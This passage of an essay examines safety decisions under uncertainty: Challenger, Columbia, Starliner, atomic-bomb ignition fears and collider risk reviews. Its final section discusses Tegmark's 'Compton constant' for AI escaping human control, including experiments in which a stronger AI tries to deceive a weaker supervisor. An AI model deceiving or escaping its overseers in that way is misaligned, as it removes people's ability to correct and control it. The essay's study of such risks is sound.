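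The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers afterwards found jet-black grease between them, a sign that gas had passed the first ring. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the telephone call in which Thiokol's engineers raised this with NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

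Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, disputed the reasoning. They argued that cold did not seem to be the deciding factor, because gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Two tests, neither done in a real joint, also suggested that a ring could seal at 30°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch but would not go against it.

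Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about 30 minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, approved the launch, and Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

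A simple count would have strengthened the engineers' case. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had damage, while all four flights at 63°F or below did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. This does not prove that a seal would fail in the cold, but the joints on Challenger were at about 28°F, according to the Rogers Commission, 25 degrees colder than on any earlier shuttle flight.

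The people with the final say on the launch never heard of the dispute.

| Person | Role | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager at Marshall | The engineers' objection and Thiokol's reversal |
| Stanley Reinartz | Mulloy's superior, and part of the launch chain | The same |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | That some at Thiokol had first advised against launching, and that the company now approved |
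| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the whole shuttle programme | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, at the top of the chain | Nothing about the objection |

Reinartz decided not to report the matter to his superiors. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the issue should be handled at his level because Thiokol had resolved it and no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

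Aldrich, Thomas and Moore were also unaware of an earlier warning. In July 1985, after gas had badly damaged a seal, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. He could do so because no rule required higher managers to consider such waivers. Challenger's last flight came next, without a recorded waiver. Mulloy testified that staff had mistakenly listed the problem as closed.

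### Why the engineers had to prove danger

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund told investigators that on that evening he came to believe he had to prove they would fail, and he could not. NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, but he didn't have the data, though he had been trying since October to get measurements of how rubber recovers its shape when cold.

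Without anyone saying so, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers who opposed the launch. Thiokol had certified the boosters on 9 January and the main readiness review was on the 15th, so by the 27th the engineers were trying to overturn an approval that their own company had signed. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that it might force NASA to wait until April. The lack of cold-weather data was a reason not to fly, but it came to be treated as a weakness in the engineers' argument.

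Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that NASA should not launch below 40°F even if the disputed data did not justify the 53°F limit, because he understood that the boosters were qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool during several hours of extreme cold.

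NASA treated another contractor the same way the next morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly with ice on the launch tower. NASA officials did not take this as a refusal, and the commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous. But the commission also thought that NASA seemed to be asking for proof of danger rather than proof of safety. The ice did not cause the accident.

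Several people had the formal power to stop the Challenger launch, but their vetoes were not independent. Five independent vetoes would almost always stop a harmful project. Here, Hardy relied on Thiokol to object if the boosters were unsafe, Thiokol's managers changed their minds after Hardy and Mulloy criticised them, and Lucas was reassured by the resulting agreement. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. According to its report, Mulloy denied that NASA had told the company to reconsider, but McDonald testified that NASA had asked for a reassessment.

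### Two estimates of the risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that NASA's working engineers put the probability of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

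NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is about 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance is less than 1 in a million. Two losses are therefore enough to reject management's estimate, but too few to estimate the risk precisely. It could have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% per flight, and it may have changed when NASA modified the shuttle after Challenger.

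The two figures also came from different sources. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate for such rockets below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

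A numerical limit on risk would not have helped if management had supplied the estimate. If NASA had refused any flight with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew, no shuttle would have flown under the engineers' estimate, but every shuttle would have passed under management's, which was one hundredth of the limit.

### Normalization of deviance

The O-rings were not supposed to erode. When hot gas began to erode them, engineers worked out how much damage a ring could take and still seal. In March 1984, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center judged the next flight acceptable because its analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches. NASA blamed the leak test, changed the test procedure and kept flying.

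The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. People notice a departure from the design, analyse it and decide it is acceptable. They then come to see it as normal and judge the next, slightly worse departure against it. In her account, this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with lives.

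Feynman had noticed the same drift and judged it more harshly. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a test ring fail. He argued that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. He also likened the repeated launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) objects that someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's staff believed each launch was safe. The board had consulted Vaughan, so its support for her account is not independent.

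One criticism of Vaughan's account is that it does not explain what happened to the people who never accepted the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a joint failure could kill a crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with "HELP!", and he came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. A rival explanation gives more weight to Thiokol's commercial interests. Boisjoly's warning that NASA might give the contract to a competitor supports this explanation, as does the commission's finding about a major customer.

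The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Normalization explains why the seals had official approval in January 1986, and commercial pressure better explains why four managers overrode engineers who had just objected. A reviewer new to the program might notice that a standard has slipped. To counter commercial pressure, the decision has to rest with someone who does not depend on the customer and can therefore safely refuse the customer's request.

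### Columbia and the call for an independent authority

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept falling foam much as it had accepted eroded O-rings. The original design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable evidence. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this event a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

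Engineers worried that the strike on Columbia's wing was dangerous but could not prove it. They were in a worse position than Boisjoly in one respect, because they might have been able to get the evidence, but shuttle managers dropped a request for satellite images that could have shown the damage.

NASA had reformed its safety system after Challenger, but budget cuts and later reorganisations had undone much of the work. The shuttle programme paid for most of the safety staff who were supposed to check it. Warwick, a Flightglobal reporter, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying a programme "should not be deciding its own margins". The board therefore recommended a technical authority that would set the engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready and be the only body able to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and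 it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the 1985 launch constraint himself. Someone with no launch date to meet would have had to approve each of the six waivers.

The shuttle programme already had one good example of independent checking. Feynman reported that a separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a sceptical customer would, and treated every error it found as serious. He rated this checking far above that done on the boosters and engines. Managers had suggested cutting back the software tests to save money.

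### How NASA handles dissent now

Programme managers at NASA control a mission's budget and schedule, while three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and crew health, oversee its technical side. NASA appoints and funds these authorities separately from the programmes (NASA, 2023). According to SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the reforms before shuttle flights resumed was satisfied that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

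NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes formal dissent, a process through which the technical authorities also guide disagreements. Someone who disagrees with a decision first explains why and consults colleagues. If the disagreement remains and is important enough for higher management to decide, the person documents it as a formal dissent. It can then go up level by level as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency. The guidance prohibits retribution because people who fear for their jobs may keep quiet. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed feared that its staff would keep quiet for this reason.

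If someone at Marshall had formally dissented under these rules in 1986, the dispute could have reached Aldrich and Moore. But someone has to be willing to start the process, and nobody on the call spoke up when a manager asked for objections.

A technical authority does not have a full veto. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, guidance from the late 2000s, made the authority's directions on technical requirements binding on a programme, but let the programme manager appeal to a higher level. The Associate Administrator, one of NASA's most senior officials, oversees both the programmes and the technical authorities, so the two are independent of each other only below that level. A practical reason for this arrangement is that every crewed flight carries some risk, and someone has to decide whether the mission justifies it.

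It is hard to measure how often dissent changes a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compared the dissent channels of US agencies and found few public cases in which one had led to a change. Successes may be under-reported, since a manager who gives way early leaves no formal dispute to record.

### The Starliner decision

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, which made it harder to steer, according to Michigan Public (2026). Engineers tested thrusters on the ground in New Mexico while the capsule stayed docked. NASA then decided to bring it back empty, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). It landed that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX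 capsule the following March, after more than nine months in space instead of the planned 8 to 14 days.

This time doubt was enough to keep the crew off the capsule, and nobody had to prove that the thrusters would fail. NASA explained that uncertainty about the thrusters and disagreement among its experts meant that the capsule did not meet the standard for carrying people. The empty capsule landed safely, but that does not show the decision was wrong, because a capsule with a 5% chance of killing its crew would also land safely 19 times out of 20.

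The choice was in some ways easier than the decision to launch Challenger, because NASA had months to make it, the astronauts were safe on the station, and another company could bring them home. It is less clear how much the technical authorities or any formal dissent contributed to the decision.

NASA's later findings were much more critical. In February 2026 it published a 311-page investigation and classed Starliner's crewed test flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware, and found gaps in the work meant to qualify the capsule for flight. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that Boeing built Starliner but NASA "accepted it and launched two astronauts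 to space", according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

Independent authorities and a route for dissent existed before Starliner's crewed launch but did not prevent it. The spacecraft already had gaps in its qualification and had run into trouble on its earlier uncrewed flights. Separate funding removes one reason for a reviewer to approve a weak case, but it does not supply missing test data or make senior managers less eager to fly.

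Independence also did not keep NASA from understating the problem afterwards. Isaacman said the agency should have declared a serious mishap at the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando (2026). NASA corrected the classification about 20 months after the thrusters failed. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly because managers in 2002 had also given a dangerous event too mild a label. Isaacman now says that no more astronauts will fly on Starliner until NASA better understands the spacecraft's faults and fixes them.

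## Physics experiments and the risk of global catastrophe

NASA could compare its estimates of the shuttle's risk with the results of 135 flights. Physicists who ask whether an experiment might destroy the world can't check their estimates this way, because nobody would survive a failure. In the 1940s they assessed whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and around 2000 whether particle colliders could create something that would consume the planet. In both cases, most of the people who assessed the risk worked on the project or in the same field, and nobody halted the experiments.

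### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that a bomb would produce heat never before seen on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse and release enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided to continue with the bomb while having the danger calculated, partly because they feared Germany would build one first.

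Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the first check. He told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski then analyzed it more fully. The surviving version of that analysis, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, but Bethe recalled that the physicists had settled the question before the test.

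The analysis compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose:

1. **Gain.** Nitrogen nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at enormous speed. Each fusion releases roughly a tenth as much energy as the splitting of a uranium nucleus.
2. **Sharing.** The particles from the reaction collide with nearby nuclei and electrons and heat them.
3. **Loss.** Hot electrons give off radiation as they pass nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

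The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the gain, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than anyone expected. The loss was still larger at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. At around 100 billion degrees, the loss was only about twice the gain. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned. In such a large volume, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy.

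"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" conceded a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

No outsider checked the calculations, because the project was secret. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that the physicists wanted their country to have the weapon, which may have made them too easy to reassure. He doubts that a few scientists, or even one country, had the right to decide for everyone that the check was good enough. But the United States could not have removed the danger by refusing, because a German test could still have ignited the atmosphere. The unilateralist's curse arises in situations like this, where each party can impose the risk on everyone by acting alone.

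Ord also describes a serious error by the same laboratory, Los Alamos. Its physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 5 megatons, assuming that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition analysis should have been below 1%, but Castle Bravo makes him doubt that it was.

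The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier work. The Castle Bravo team made its best guess about lithium, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst about nitrogen and still found a net loss of energy. Later evidence supports them. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reports new calculations by the Livermore laboratory, which Batzel directed. By then physicists had measured the main reactions. Even assuming reaction rates well above the measured ones and an explosion of 375 megatons, the laboratory found that the burning died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Livermore designed nuclear weapons, so it was no more independent than Los Alamos, but other physicists could check the measurements.

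### The limit of three in a million

Compton is often said to have set a numerical limit on this risk. The source is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In Buck's account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

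If Compton did set this limit, he had a criterion for stopping a project over the risk of global catastrophe decades before anyone proposed one for AI. The limit was also permissive. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, not counting future generations.

Applying the limit would have required an estimate of the risk, and there does not seem to have been one. The physicist Adrian Kent found no way to derive a probability from the 1946 analysis. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he nevertheless thinks Compton probably made the statement, because Compton never corrected Buck. That is modest evidence, since Compton died in 1962. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's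 1956 memoir almost word for word. The number has also changed in the retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe rejected the figure. He wrote in 1976 that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

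Bethe's objection is right in one sense. Engineers can count how often a backup generator fails to start, but whether nitrogen can burn in this way is a fixed fact, and repeating the test would not change the answer. However, a probability can also express how confident someone is in a calculation. Bethe once used more cautious language, when he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

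### Strangelets, black holes and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started, some people feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, but mentioned that it might create a strangelet, a possibility he called implausible. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) reports that this caused more alarm than the idea of a black hole had.

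A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. For one to destroy the Earth, five conditions would have to hold. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. A lump would then have to survive as it slowed down in ordinary matter, and absorb nuclei in a reaction that never stopped. The charge matters because ordinary nuclei are positive, so only a negative strangelet would attract them rather than repel them. Physicists had strong theoretical arguments against the first three conditions.

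They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, some with more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions could start a runaway reaction, the Moon should no longer exist.

Suppose the Moon has survived 10²⁰ collisions (an invented number) like those in the collider. The chance of disaster per collision is then probably below 3 in 10²⁰, by the rule used for reactor accidents. RHIC's reviewers expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the total risk would be below 6 in a billion.

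This argument has a gap, because the products of the two kinds of collision move at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, and the debris continues forward at close to the speed of light. A strangelet made this way might break apart, or fly out of the other side of the Moon, before it could absorb anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so some of the debris may be almost at rest. Debris slower than about 11 kilometres per second cannot escape the Earth's gravity.

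Arnon Dar and two colleagues offered one answer for RHIC. Cosmic rays sometimes collide with each other in space, and those collisions can also leave slow-moving products. Any dangerous strangelets among these products would eventually fall into stars and make them explode, which astronomers would see. The observed number of exploding stars therefore limits how often such collisions can produce dangerous strangelets.

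The gap mattered again for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened near Geneva in 2008. The main fear was microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined what would happen if it did not. A fast, electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is evidence that this kind is not dangerous. A neutral one could pass straight through the Earth, but not through a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are dead stars dense enough to trap it. Cosmic rays have hit such stars for billions of years and the stars are still there, so a black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly is very unlikely to exist.

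This closes most of the gap, but the argument now depends on more assumptions, including what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of and how old certain stars are.

### Who chose the reviewers

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, chose four physicists to review the risks of RHIC: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Busza led one of the experiments planned for the collider. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, adds that a delay could have benefited CERN, Brookhaven's rival. The four concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and saw no reason to delay. RHIC began operating in 2000.

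CERN also chose its own reviewers. Four of the five people who wrote its 2008 safety report, including Mangano, worked there. A panel of outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council then endorsed the report.

Few people outside particle physics could have done these reviews, and a laboratory that ignored its own experts would be worse than one that relied on them. Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, the reviewers published their reasoning so that others could find mistakes in it, as Kent soon did for RHIC.

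### Kent's criticism of the accepted risk

Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He objected to the levels of risk that the reviewers had called safe. Each calculation gave an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, the bounds allow the following expected losses:

| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
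|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound by Dar and colleagues | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Busza and colleagues had at first calculated bounds ten times higher than these for the Moon. They wrote that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million decades, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so the bound was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

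Kent compared these figures with the precautions that regulators require against radiation. He calculated that to be equally careful about a global catastrophe, a laboratory would have to keep the risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if it gave no weight to future generations. The main bound from exploding stars is 2 million times higher than that. Some people would want a much lower limit, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

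The RHIC reviewers accepted part of this criticism. They removed the reassuring descriptions from their paper and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. They admitted that some additional pessimistic assumptions could invalidate their bounds, but held that the theoretical arguments alone were enough to rule out a disaster. Kent himself stresses that an upper bound is not an estimate. Someone who searches a house and finds no tiger may be able to prove only that the chance of a tiger is below 1 in 1,000, though the real chance is much smaller.

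That reply is a reasonable defence of the decision to run RHIC, but it differs from the argument the public first heard. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments based partly on the original paper, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again after the revision. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the old version.

Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with advice from experts with no stake in it. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended that one team make the case for safety while another looks for flaws. Physicists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right. This saves time in ordinary research, but it is far too careless when the idea is that an experiment might end the world.

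### Why US courts did not stop the LHC

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) until the US government had studied its dangers. They relied on a law that requires an environmental review of "major federal actions". The judge ruled in September, 16 days after CERN switched the collider on. The United States had contributed $531 million, but the judge found that its share of the funding and its control over the project were too small to make the LHC a federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction.

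An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 on different grounds, holding that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat of harm, and that the US government did not control the collider in any case. Neither court weighed the competing physics arguments. The objectors had to show a credible danger before a court would examine whether the experiment was safe.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

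Some physicists would have claimed to meet Kent's proposed limit easily, though it looks strict. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that Mangano, speaking at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Johnson objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the probability it gives.

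Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second the case in which it contains a serious flaw. A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed:

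- The sound case contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion.
- The flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 1 in 10⁴⁰ would barely change the total, because almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Bethe's "impossible" amounts to setting P(X|A) to zero, which also leaves the second term unchanged.

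A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model that applies it or the arithmetic. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Theories also change. Wilczek gave theoretical reasons why colliders of that era could not make black holes, but Johnson notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions.

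One weakness of the formula is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails. Most errors in a paper on strangelets would not make strangelets dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe after such a failure were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would stay at about 1 in a billion. The formula therefore cannot show that the LHC was risky, but it does show that an extremely small estimate needs support from outside the calculation that produced it.

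A second argument can provide that support if it does not share the first one's flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million, and the risk from the flawed case in the example falls to 1 in a billion. The collider reviews partly did this by combining theory with evidence from the Moon and stars. Ord suggests that Los Alamos could have had a separate team analyse ignition from the beginning and a red team argue against going ahead.

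### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies make a calculation like the one attributed to Compton. He and three MIT students define the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark wants several companies to calculate it by an agreed method, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety measures. He estimates it at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

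Compton's name is an unfortunate choice, since his number probably never came from a calculation. Bethe was confident because known physical laws limit how much energy burning air can keep. No comparable law limits what an AI system can do to its overseers. Natural events also provided evidence that colliders were safe, but there is no such evidence for AI, because no system far more capable than people has existed.

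Tegmark and his students used games as a substitute, in which a weaker AI system supervised a stronger one that tried to deceive or outwit it. They measured how the supervisor's success changed with the difference in ability, then extrapolated to larger differences. When the stronger system had an advantage that would win a chess player about ten games in eleven, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in the game where it did best. Other researchers can repeat such experiments and see the assumptions behind them. But a real system might not try to escape, or might find a method that no game includes, so the probability of losing control could be much lower or higher than the games suggest.

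A company would also have to estimate how often its models acquire dangerous goals, how often monitoring misses them, and whether these failures tend to happen together. Much of this would be expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public decisions about risk, defends using such judgements on the grounds that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that a decision-maker who has to choose has nothing better to use.

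The formula for flawed arguments can raise a very low risk estimate by a much larger factor than it lowers a high one. Suppose someone gives Tegmark's model a 50% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 10% if it is not. The overall estimate falls from 90% to 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is still alarming. Now suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but its argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case. The overall estimate rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the company's figure.

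The companies would also have to agree on what they are measuring. A 1% chance of losing control of one model in its first month is very different from a 1% chance for the whole industry over a decade. Someone would then have to set the level of risk at which a company must stop. If each company chose its own limit after calculating its risk, it could describe whatever figure it got as a comfortable margin, which is the mistake Kent found in the first RHIC review.
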